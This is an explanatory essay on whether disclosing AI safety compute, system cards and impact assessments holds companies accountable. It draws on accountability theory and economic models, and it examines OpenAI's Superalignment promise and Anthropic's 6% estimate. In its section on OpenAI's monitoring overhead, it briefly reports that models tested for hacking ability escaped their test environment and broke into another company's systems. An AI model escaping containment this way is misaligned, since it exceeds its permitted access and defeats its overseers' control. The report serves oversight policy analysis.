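# Public disclosure of AI safety spending, system documentation and impact assessments: does it make companies accountable?

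## What is disclosed, to whom, and what accountability requires

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), disclosure means that an organisation publishes information outsiders would otherwise lack. Researchers, investors, campaigners and some governments want AI companies to disclose how much they invest in safety, how they built and tested their systems, and what effects a system will have where people use it. Supporters hope that companies will behave better if they have to show their conduct. But a company can publish a great deal without changing its conduct, so it is an open question whether disclosure changes what companies do.

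### Three objects of disclosure

Safety investment is the money, staff and computing power that a company devotes to making its AI systems safe and to governing them. Computing power, or compute, is the processing capacity a company uses to train, run and experiment with models. In September 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it spent on AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

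A system card is a document that a company publishes with a new AI system, describing how it made the system, what tests it ran, and what limits and risks it found. (A model card does this for a single model.) In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) sorted 831 proposed safety measures from 13 frameworks. Their term "system documentation" covers technical specifications, intended uses, capabilities and limitations. In 2025, several companies tested new models, could not rule out that they could help a novice develop a biological weapon, and released them with extra safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). A reader would look in the system cards for those tests, their results and the safeguards.

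An impact assessment, made before or during use, is a structured account of whom a particular application may affect and how. For example, an employer that buys software to rank job applicants would set out which data the ranking draws on, which groups of applicants might score lower and why, who checks the rankings, and how a rejected applicant could object. The system card for the underlying model cannot include this information, because the model's developer does not know the employer's applicants or vacancies. Saeri and colleagues classify the assessment of societal impact under governance and oversight, and system documentation under transparency. That seems right, because an employer can assess its hiring tool carefully and never show anyone the result.

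### Accountability as a relationship

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, distinguished accountability from transparency in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). People often use the two words interchangeably. Bovens was writing about the European Union, whose critics complained of accountability deficits, and he wanted a definition narrow enough for a researcher to establish whether a given body was accountable. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge what it did, and the actor may then face consequences.

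Disclosure supplies at most one part of this, the account. Bovens does not count propaganda or information given to the general public as an account, because an account must be addressed to a specific forum and must justify conduct as well as describe it. By that standard, a system card on a company's website, which nobody in particular has the job of reading, provides information for an account but is not one itself. Openness is a precondition of accountability because it can give a forum facts, but it does not create the forum.

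Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it he sees only the "non-committal provision of information". He counts a wide range of consequences, including fines, penal sanctions, a forced resignation, a veto over a decision, and bad press that ruins a public career. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequence itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to press the minister. This broad reading matters for AI because few outsiders can fine an AI company, but many can embarrass it, decline to buy from it or sell its shares. If such informal pressure counts, accountability for AI companies could exist well before any regulator has strong powers. However,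 Bovens calls it an empirical question whether interest groups and public panels amount to full accountability mechanisms, since they often lack the means to judge and to sanction.

Bovens's framework needs some adjustment for companies, because public bodies usually owe an account to somebody by virtue of their office, whereas a private developer may owe one only to its owners and the courts. *State of the Evidence* (Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido, 2023), a review of research on algorithmic transparency in the public sector, applies the framework to algorithms and likewise concludes that disclosure is a means to accountability but cannot guarantee it. AI also worsens what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, the difficulty of working out who contributed what to a decision. For example, one company trains the model inside a hiring tool, another may build the product around it, and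 the employer decides how much weight to give its ranking of applicants. Bovens's simplest remedy is to hold the whole organisation responsible instead of searching for the guilty official, but a hiring tool may involve three organisations, each able to blame the others.

### Choices in the design of a scheme

Two people who both favour disclosure may want quite different things, because any scheme involves at least five choices.

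Disclosure can be voluntary or required. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, a document describing how they plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable. Most practices of this kind remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal duties. Bovens accepts that an obligation to give an account may be informal or even self-imposed, as when an organisation submits to a voluntary audit, but not that the actor may give whatever account it pleases. A company that publishes voluntarily can usually choose which week to measure, and it can stop publishing after an unflattering one.

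Companies can disclose information to everyone or only to a regulator. Belfield (2025) notes in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that sixteen companies promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to be open about how they assess and manage risk, except where openness would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They also promised to share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have developers report confidentially to the federal government every quarter on how far they have automated their own research. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* generally favors public release, because outside experts could then model the trends and publish on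 them. A regulator with a full confidential report may hold a company to account far better than a public with a thin one, since it can ask follow-up questions and may have power to act on the answers. But when the report is secret, nobody outside can tell whether the regulator did its job.

A disclosure may follow a standard form or one the company chooses, and the choice can substantially change the figures reported. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an illustrative breakdown of a company's compute. In it, 64% goes to capabilities research, defined as research and development that makes models more capable, even if it also serves other purposes. Another 4% goes to research without that effect, chiefly safety research, and a further 4% to classifiers that watch for misuse by customers. The company could honestly report its safety share as 4% of all compute,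 about 6% of research compute, or 8% of all compute if it counts the classifiers as safety. Readers therefore learn very little from comparing companies' percentages unless the companies use the same denominator and categories. For corporate reporting in general, Partnership on AI's *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* recommends that companies apply the standards they already use for sustainability and other non-financial reporting, with extra guidance on AI, rather than creating a new standard.

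Verification means that someone independent of the company checks that a disclosed statement is true. The 6% is Anthropic's own estimate. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants companies to report regularly how they divide their compute and third-party auditors to confirm it. He regards the audit as essential and publication as ideal but not essential. A company can allow an outside check without making all the evidence public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data and staff interviews. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

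Finally, a disclosure can concern inputs, processes or outcomes. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later restatement of the actor-and-forum idea, similarly lists procedures, performance and outcomes as the possible content of an account. A share of compute is an input. A system card mostly describes process, such as how the company trained and tested the system, though it also includes results from laboratory tests rather than real-world use. An impact assessment concerns outcomes, but an employer that writes one before using the tool can only forecast them.

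Checking gets harder along this scale. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". An auditor can count chip-hours, but counting the applicants whom a hiring tool wrongly turned down takes a judgement about who deserved the job. Yet those applicants are what people care about, and 6% of research compute could go to excellent safety research or to work that leads nowhere.

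### Who might use the information

Bovens observes that public bodies face a "problem of many eyes" because several forums watch them at once, each wanting different information and applying its own criteria. AI companies face much the same problem.

Regulators can compare a company's statements with its legal duties, demand more detail, and impose penalties where the law provides them. Investors want to price risk. Partnership on AI says that ordinary financial filings do not capture matters such as liability, fast-moving regulation and changes to the workforce, and that investors also want to know how a company oversees such risks and how its approach compares with competitors'. A dissatisfied investor can sell shares or vote against the board. Buyers, such as the employer with the hiring tool, can refuse to sign a contract or write conditions into it. A system card is useful to them mainly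 if it covers their intended use.

Journalists and researchers seldom have formal power over a company, but they can turn its documents into information that others can act on. A researcher can notice that a company dropped a test it ran on its previous model, and a journalist can put pressure on the company by reporting it. Where companies disclose nothing, some reporters have investigated their systems from the outside. Valderrama and colleagues describe a study by Nicholas Diakopoulos of five journalistic investigations that reverse-engineered algorithms to hold their makers to account.

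The people a system affects have the strongest interest in it but usually have little power to challenge it. A rejected applicant could contest a ranking, complain to a regulator or sue, but only after learning that software had ranked her. She won't learn that from a 60-page technical document about the underlying model. She needs a short notice that names the tool, and a person to whom she can object. Saeri and colleagues accordingly treat explanations and recourse for users as a separate category from documentation.

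### The case for disclosure, and a test of it

Proponents of disclosure start from the fact that AI companies know far more than anyone else about systems that affect the public. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that details of the technology and its risks have come mainly from the companies. The companies' leaders now make the argument too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) argues that the public needs more information while the world considers slowing AI development, and Wheatley quotes the company's wish to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows". On this view, society then decides what to do with the information. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, collects similar statements from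 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and remarks that such promises are easy to put off. She asks the companies to start by disclosing the compute used to train each model, a figure they already have.

This is an argument about what the public is entitled to know, and it can hold even if disclosure never changes a company's behaviour. The claim that disclosure makes companies accountable is stronger and needs a mechanism, such as investors or customers who punish companies for bad news. Amodei, who had supported transparency rules, wrote in June 2026 that it was time to go beyond them to binding regulation, with compulsory testing and a power to block the release of unsafe models, which would add what Bovens calls consequences.

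Four questions can test the stronger claim: whether the company published something, whether it was true, whether anyone used it, and whether the company's conduct changed. Anthropic has published its 6% figure. So far the only evidence that the figure is true is the company's word, though there is a plan for evaluators from several organisations to monitor such measures. Reporters and policy writers have cited the figure, which is a modest use. The figure covers a single week in July, so it can't show whether conduct changed. Showing that disclosure changed conduct would require a series of figures and some reason to think the company would not have moved its compute anyway.

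The last two questions need separate answers, because conduct can change even when hardly anyone reads what an organisation publishes. Bovens gives the example of school inspectors in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, who put their reports on individual schools online. He found little evidence that many parents changed schools or complained because of the detailed reports, but head teachers felt increasingly obliged to account for themselves in public. The example appears in a footnote and rests on little research, but it is a reason not to dismiss a disclosure merely because few people read it.

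## Why disclosure might change conduct, and why it might not

The head teachers in Bovens's example felt answerable to parents who mostly weren't reading. A well-known argument in economics assumes instead that readers pay enough attention to notice what a company leaves out. Companies then disclose even when no law requires it, because silence hurts them more than bad news does. Economists call this unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) each prove a version of it.

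### How silence unravels

Grossman gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box can hold up to 100 apples, that the seller has counted them, and that he cannot lie on the label. If he labels the box "at least six", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If he leaves the box unlabelled, they conclude that it is empty. The seller foresees this and prints the true number, even if he has no competitors.

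The same reasoning works with several companies. Suppose five AI companies have safety scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and customers pay each company what they believe its score to be. Each company can prove its score or stay silent, and customers assume that a silent company has the average score of all the silent ones. At first all five are silent, so customers value each at 50. The companies at 70 and 90 gain by disclosing. The average of the remaining three is 30, so the company at 50 discloses too. That lowers the average to 20, so the company at 30 also discloses. Only the company at 10 stays silent, and customers can infer that it has the lowest score.

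If disclosure costs 15, counting auditors, staff time and what competitors learn from the report, a company will disclose only when its score minus 15 is more than staying silent is worth.

| Still silent | Value of silence | Who discloses if it is free | Who discloses if it costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 90 and 70 | 90 (left with 75) and 70 (left with 55) |
| 10, 30, 50 | 30 | 50 | 50 (left with 35) |
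| 10, 30 | 20 | 30 | Nobody, as 30 would be left with 15 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody | Does not arise |

The company at 10 stays silent, and now the company at 30 does too, because customers undervalue it by only 10 and correcting them would cost 15. If the cost rose above 20, the company at 50 would also stay silent. When disclosure is costly, then, the weaker companies stay silent, and they are the ones outsiders most need to know about.

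In Milgrom's proof for the case where disclosure is free, any company can reveal its true quality, so none will accept a valuation below it. If customers are also right on average, meaning that their average valuation equals the average true quality, they must value every company at exactly its true quality.

Disclosure affects conduct as well as information, because it lets a company collect the reward for its own safety work instead of sharing it with its competitors. Suppose the company at 30 could raise its quality to 50 by spending 12. If nobody discloses, the improvement raises the average from 50 to 54, so the company gains only 4 and won't make it. If everybody discloses for free, the company gains 20 and makes the improvement.

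However, if Grossman's assumptions hold, a law that compels disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying, because companies would disclose anyway. Campaigners' case for mandatory disclosure therefore depends on those assumptions being wrong.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

For disclosure to change conduct, someone must be able to check what a company says. In Grossman's examples, a jeweller's statement of a diamond's weight is easy to check, but a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is not, partly because it is unclear what "best" means. A count of chip-hours is also easy to check if an auditor can see the records, while "our models are safe" has the same problem as the doctor's claim. Buyers in Grossman's model treat a seller who won't guarantee a statement as if he had said nothing. An equally strict reader would give Anthropic no credit for its 6% until an outsider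 had confirmed it.

Grossman also considers sellers who cannot prove their product's quality. They can offer a warranty, since a car buyer who can't judge how well a car is built can still tell when it breaks down. An AI company could similarly promise to pay for any harm its system causes. But Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality, whereas harm from an AI system can also depend on how the customer uses it, as when an employer misuses a good hiring tool.

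Readers must also draw conclusions from silence, which people often fail to do. *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014), a review of the economics and psychology of the subject, describes research on films that studios release without first showing them to critics. Studios do this when they expect bad reviews, so audiences ought to be suspicious. Yet these films initially do better than films that critics saw in advance and mostly disliked. If customers in the example above always valued a silent company at 50, only the companies at 90 and 70 would gain by disclosing, and the two worst would stay overvalued.

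An AI company's silence may be hard to interpret. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments allow some secrecy, so a company with excellent tests for biological weapons may have a good reason to publish little. Another company may be silent because it never ran the test. A duty to publish results can also weaken the incentive to obtain them. A company might think its score is equally likely to be 10 or 90. Without a test, customers value it at 50. With a test and compulsory publication, they value it at 10 or 90, which also averages 50, so the company has no financial reason to pay for the test. A rule can avoid this by specifying which tests a company must run as well as what it must publish.

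Readers also have limited time. Milgrom shows that if a buyer can take in only a few facts out of many, the seller will report the most favourable ones. A company with 40 test results might highlight its best five. A sensible reader infers that the other 35 are no better than the worst of the five, but can't tell whether they are nearly as good or far worse.

Finally, the people whose opinion affects the company's income must care about the quality in question. Grossman assumes that all buyers rank products in the same way. AI companies answer to customers, investors, staff and legislators, who may disagree about whether a large safety budget is reassuring or wasteful. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) argues that a company may do better to say nothing when it is unsure what its audience wants. The person harmed is also often not the customer. When a hiring tool wrongly rejects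 an applicant, the applicant is harmed, and the employer who bought the tool may never learn of the mistake.

This last assumption seems the most doubtful for AI. An auditor can check a company's figures, and a standard form can show what the company left out, but neither will make buyers care about harm to other people.

### The action cycle

Archon Fung, David Weil and colleagues studied disclosure laws in practice. Their 2004 paper, *The Political Economy of Transparency*, describes a six-part "action cycle". A disclosure rule produces new information, and users notice it, weigh it up and change what they do. The organisation that disclosed the information then notices the change and responds.

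For example, a law might require suppliers of hiring tools to publish the tools' error rates for different groups of applicants. For this to lead a supplier to fix its tool, a personnel manager has to see the rates while she is still choosing, understand them, and choose a different supplier because of them. The supplier that loses the sale then has to realise that the error rates were the reason, and fix the tool. If it thinks it lost the sale because of its price, it may offer a discount and leave the errors unfixed.

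According to Fung and colleagues, disclosure generally works only when the information becomes "embedded" in the ordinary decisions of both its users and the organisation disclosing it. Users need information that they value and understand, and they need it when and where they make decisions. They also need to be able to act on it. Labels on hazardous substances in American workplaces had little impact, partly because workers could not easily change jobs or conditions. The disclosing organisation needs to see how users' reactions affect its own goals and be able to respond. Carmakers with a design cycle of three or four years cannot respond quickly when buyers avoid a car that is prone to roll over.

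A disclosure policy can change behaviour without achieving its aim, and Fung and colleagues distinguish a policy that has effects from one that is effective. Nutrition labels in the United States were meant to reduce heart disease and cancer. If shoppers ignore the label on a packet of cookies, it has no effect. If they use it to buy cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, it has an effect but does not do what Congress wanted. Disclosure can also lead to harm. American laws that publish the addresses of convicted sex offenders were supposed to help residents keep their distance, but some neighbours used the lists to carry out vigilante attacks (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005, *From Food to Finance*).

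Some of the 15 American disclosure systems in that study were highly effective, some moderately effective and others ineffective. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined 18 policies, some of them international, and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for. These policies also had advantages that voluntary AI disclosures lack, because the book defines a transparency system as a government mandate that produces comparable facts at regular intervals.

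Some AI disclosures fit the cycle better than others. Error rates for a hiring tool could easily inform a purchasing decision. It is less clear whose routine decisions would change if they learned that a company spends 6% of its research compute on safety. A business choosing a model to write software will mostly care how well it codes. The more likely users of the spending figure are investors, legislators, and researchers deciding where to work, and it would change the company's conduct only if the company noticed their reactions and cared about them.

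### Rewarding what can be measured

If the cycle does work and outsiders begin to reward companies for a published figure, the reward may distort the companies' behaviour. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employers who want a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and other things the tests missed. Teachers may also cheat, as one in South Carolina did in 1989, when her employers caught her giving pupils the answers.

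In the model, a worker has a single pool of attention, and giving more of it to one task makes it harder to give more to any other. He therefore moves it to whichever task brings the greatest reward. For example, a homeowner could pay a builder a bonus for finishing on time but cannot measure care. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without care, the best bonus is zero, because any positive bonus would draw all the builder's effort into speed. With a flat fee, he is still willing to do some work and to divide it as the homeowner asks.

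The result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. In a more general version, the best reward for the measured task is a fraction whose numerator is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of slightly more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly further effort on the unmeasured task gets harder. For example, suppose B₁ is 4 and B₂ is 6. If the tasks compete and C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half, the numerator falls from 4 to 1, so the reward should be small. If the tasks help each other and the ratio is minus one half, the numerator rises from 4 to 7, and a large reward makes sense.

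Holmstrom and Milgrom were writing about pay, but a published safety share that attracts praise, customers or recruits gives a company a similar incentive to favor what is measured. It is harder to measure how well the company chooses research questions, or whether it would delay a profitable release after a worrying test. A company under pressure to report 10% instead of 6% could fund better research, run large experiments of little value, or reclassify existing work as safety. Larsen and Dean's illustrative company could already report anything from 4% to 8% without changing what it did. But pressure to raise the figure may also improve research, because safety researchers who are short of chips can't run their best experiments, and a published figure might get them more.

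The multitask problem is a reason not to attach large rewards to one number while something equally important goes unmeasured, but it doesn't show that companies should publish nothing. Publishing several measures would help, if readers can absorb them. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that employers who can't measure the work they want can restrict what else a worker does. The equivalent for AI would be a rule against releasing a model before certain tests are finished, which would constrain the company's conduct directly.

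### Objections to transparency itself

In *Seeing without knowing*, the media and technology scholars Ananny and Crawford object that people sometimes treat seeing a system as the same as knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They trace the history of transparency as an ideal and describe ten limitations to applying it.

People can see an AI system without understanding it. Valderrama and colleagues describe three sources of opacity identified by Jenna Burrell. An organisation may deliberately keep a system secret, readers may lack the expertise to understand it, and the system may be too complex for human reasoning. Publication directly addresses only the secrecy. If a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, people can download the model and still be unable to explain why it ranked one applicant above another.

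Knowing about a system also doesn't give people power over it. A rejected applicant might learn exactly why a tool gave her a low score and still have no right to a human decision. Like Bovens's definition of accountability, this objection counts against the idea that disclosure is enough, but not against disclosure as one part of a larger arrangement, because a forum with power is of little use without information.

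In their 2010 paper "The Failure of Mandated Disclosure", the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider raised the more practical objection that mandated disclosures are very numerous and often go unread. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, the paper takes 12 pages to list American disclosure requirements, from payday loans to towed cars. In California, for example, funeral directors must tell customers that no scientific evidence shows that a sealed casket will preserve human remains.

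Other research supports the complaint. In one study in the same review, fewer than 3% of consumers read website privacy policies. Another study estimated that the time Americans would need to read them all was worth $652 billion a year. A review of about 400 articles concluded that product warnings had no measurable effect on users' behaviour or on safety. Unread documents may also give false comfort. In a further study, 75% of consumers thought that if a site had a privacy policy, it protected their privacy. Somebody who hears that a company has published a 200-page system card could easily make the same mistake.

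Disclosure may even make conduct worse. In experiments by Cain and colleagues, described by Loewenstein and colleagues, advisers helped people estimate quantities but had a financial interest in misleading them. When the experimenters disclosed this interest, the advisers did better and the people they advised did worse. In a related survey, people imagined earning $50 if somebody overestimated the number of jelly beans in a jar. They thought exaggerating was less unethical if that person knew about the $50. Psychologists call this moral licensing. An AI company that has published a warning about its model might likewise feel freer to release it. But this is at most a possibility to look for, because the experiments tested individuals giving advice, while a company's decision to release a model involves lawyers, competitors and large sums of money.

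### Who reads, and who writes

Disclosure may work even if the public doesn't read the documents, as long as somebody does. Very few savers study company accounts, but analysts and fund managers do, and their reactions quickly move share prices. Campaigners can turn technical records into rankings that ordinary readers can use. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest publishing information in standard, machine-readable formats to make such work easier. They also cite research suggesting that the American rules on hazardous chemicals at work have more impact where a union can interpret the information.

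This reply holds only if there are intermediaries with expertise, time and some independence. *Transparent to whom* concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. Intermediaries also have their own interests. Fung and colleagues note that a local environmental group may exaggerate a danger to attract members. An AI evaluator might instead be tempted to play down a danger if it relies on a company's goodwill for access to the next model.

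Companies also often seem to respond to disclosure requirements even when their customers don't. Loewenstein and colleagues call this the telltale heart effect, after Edgar Allan Poe's story of a murderer who confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's heart. Most studies they review find that calorie labels have little or no effect on what diners order. But one study found that five fast-food chains with outlets in areas with labelling laws added more healthy main dishes than four chains elsewhere. Average calories per main dish changed no differently in the two groups, so the response was partly cosmetic.

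Companies might respond to disclosure because they feel guilty, or because they overestimate how many people are looking. Loewenstein and colleagues suspect the latter and wonder whether the effect will last once companies realise that few people care. A more lasting effect might come from what a company learns about itself by writing the report. To publish its safety share, it has to decide what counts as safety and add up the chip-hours. The board then sees the total, perhaps for the first time. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, puts companies in a similar position. It doesn't require a code of ethics for senior financial officers, but a company without one must explain why, and adopting a code may be easier than writing the explanation.

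### Telling the accounts apart

If unravelling is at work, the safest companies should publish first, voluntarily, and customers or investors should think less of those that stay silent. Weaker companies should then publish too. If the same few companies publish year after year and the others lose no business, readers are not taking silence as a sign of weaker safety, as the theory assumes they will. High transparency scores wouldn't be conclusive, since a company can be open about poor safety work.

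Under the action cycle, by contrast, users should change their behaviour first and companies should respond afterwards, most strongly where users can go elsewhere. But companies sometimes anticipate the reaction. Fung and colleagues mention manufacturers that promised large cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures came out. So an early change could mean that the company feared how readers would react, or that it learned something from compiling the numbers. To separate these explanations, a researcher could compare companies that publish a report with companies that prepare the same report only for their own boards. If both groups change, writing the report matters more than publishing it. If the change fades once the publishing companies find that nobody is reading, they were probably reacting to readers they had expected.

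Distortion is harder to detect, because the published measure improves while something unpublished gets worse. Outsiders relying only on the company's disclosures would see a success. Somebody with inside access would need to check whether the extra safety compute went to useful experiments, or whether staff had moved away from work that the figure doesn't count. If moral licensing occurred, companies that had disclosed their risks would then take greater ones than similar companies that had not disclosed theirs.

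Most of these tests need a comparison with companies that did not disclose, and information about readers as well as companies. Such studies are rare. In 2014, Loewenstein and colleagues knew of no field experiment on any kind of disclosure that examined how disclosers and readers interact. They also warn that studies asking people how they would respond to a disclosure tend to overstate the response, because saying you would switch supplier is easier than doing it.

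## What companies have revealed about their safety spending

Outsiders know too little about AI companies' safety spending to make such comparisons. The public record consists mainly of a promise that OpenAI reportedly broke, one week's figures from Anthropic, and rough estimates by people with no access to the companies' accounts.

### A target and a promise

Twenty-four academics published an open letter on 24 October 2023 calling on companies to spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and governance. They included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI. Verdict reported that the signatories feared people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. They also thought that companies, governments and militaries might feel forced to use such systems widely because they would be faster and cheaper than human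 workers. The proposed third was a share of total spending, so it covered salaries as well as chips, and governance as well as technical research. It was a target rather than a measure of what any company actually spent.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had made a narrower promise in July 2023, covering only computing power and one area of safety research. It set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined, and promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over four years.

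It was also ambiguous. Someone familiar with the team told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that OpenAI never set clear rules for calculating the 20%, as Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported in Fortune. The source mentioned three possible readings. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023, the team would have received roughly the following amounts:

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
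|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Most of it in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

The words "secured to date" also limited the promise to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's compute then doubled every year, the team would get only 2.5% of the total by the fourth year, even on the most generous reading. Many people who heard "20%" probably thought it meant a fifth of all OpenAI's compute.

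OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members, in May 2024. Half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They agreed that the team was short of compute but disagreed about when the shortage began. OpenAI reassessed the team's chip budget every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

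In 2026 the New Yorker reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. Older chips do less work per hour, so a share measured in chip-hours would overstate the computing power the team had. The investigation drew on memos compiled by Sutskever and notes by Amodei, who now runs a competitor. Neither man is a neutral witness, but the figure fits what Kahn's sources had said two years earlier.

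The loosest reading of the promise allows 1% to 2% a year for the first three years. But OpenAI closed the team before the end of the first year, so the team could not receive the rest.

OpenAI made the promise without committing to report its progress, and the public learned of the shortfall from leaks ten months later. Leaking was risky because departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their shares if they criticised it. After the news site Vox reported this, Altman said he was embarrassed, OpenAI had never used the clause, and it was already changing the paperwork. Exposure may have helped to change the exit agreements within days, but it could do much less for the Superalignment team, which no longer existed when Kahn's report appeared.

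### Anthropic's 6%

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published three measurements, including an estimate that safety took about 6% of its research compute. The other two covered how much of its research and development is done by AI and how well the company oversees its AI agents. Wheatley reports that Anthropic also explained its methods in detail so that other developers could measure the same things. The methods may eventually matter more than the 6% figure, because readers could compare the figure with another company's if both used the same method.

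The 6% is a share of the company's research compute during one week in July, not of all its compute. According to EconoTimes, AI-driven research and development took about 12% of the same research compute. The two shares may overlap because AI agents can run safety experiments, so adding them together could count some compute twice.

Figures for a single week can mislead in either direction. Suppose a company normally uses 100 units of research compute a week, 6 of them on safety. If it starts a large training run and its research compute doubles to 200 units, the safety share falls to 3%, although the safety researchers have as much compute as before. When the run ends, the share returns to 6%, and the company could present this as a doubling of its commitment to safety. A yearly average would be much harder to misread.

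Anthropic described its figures as a snapshot and said it would expect them to shift if companies coordinated to slow AI development, as Amodei had urged days earlier. The company also had a practical use for the figures in mind, beyond informing the public. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents. Enforcing either rule would first require measuring how a company divides its compute.

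Anthropic therefore had a political reason to publish, as well as an interest in looking responsible. But 6% isn't especially flattering, particularly beside the third that Bengio, Hinton and the others had asked for. A company inventing a figure to impress people would probably have chosen a higher one. This is weak evidence that the estimate is honest, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic defined safety work sensibly.

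Outside evaluators are meant to monitor measures such as the 6%. They will have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and they will also check the company's safety practices and report incidents.

Anthropic's percentage is less than a fifth of the one the 2023 letter recommended, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the letter concerned budgets and Anthropic measured compute. A company could employ many safety researchers and give them few chips. Even so, spending on staff probably can't close the gap. Suppose that chips account for four-fifths of a company's research budget and staff for the remaining fifth. If safety gets 6% of the chips, then even if every employee works on safety, its share of the budget is just under 25%. Unless staff cost far more than that relative to chips, a company that devotes 6% of its research compute to safety spends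 well under a third of its research budget on it.

### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

In August 2026, OpenAI published an estimate that a new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI said that it would not bill customers for this. It introduced the system after models it was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code.

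A reader who sees 20% at OpenAI and 6% at Anthropic might think that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety. The figures don't support this, because OpenAI's is an addition to the cost of some of its work, while Anthropic's is a share of all its research compute. To convert one into the other, we would need to know how much of OpenAI's work the system covers. Suppose OpenAI uses 100 units of compute for research before adding any monitoring:

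| Work that OpenAI monitors | Compute added by monitoring | Monitoring as a share of the new total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 2 units | About 2% |
| 50 units | 10 units | About 9% |
| All 100 units | 20 units | About 17% |

Even this would give only the cost of monitoring, and OpenAI's safety research would add to its total. A fair comparison would also require both companies to treat monitoring in the same way. OpenAI's safety share could therefore be lower or higher than Anthropic's.

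Compute figures also leave out some of the costs of safety. OpenAI said in the same announcement that it had stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Such delays can greatly reduce a company's sales and help its competitors, without necessarily adding to the compute it counts as safety work. A company that holds back a dangerous model may therefore sacrifice more for safety than one that funds a large safety research team, yet report a smaller share of compute used for safety.

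### Estimates from outside

Since companies publish so little about their safety spending, some people have tried to infer their priorities from other public information. In January 2026 one blogger used a language model to classify research publications by title as safety, capabilities or something else. He covered 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's, and 233 papers listed by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He estimated that the safety share had risen over time at OpenAI, risen slightly at Google DeepMind, and clearly fallen at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

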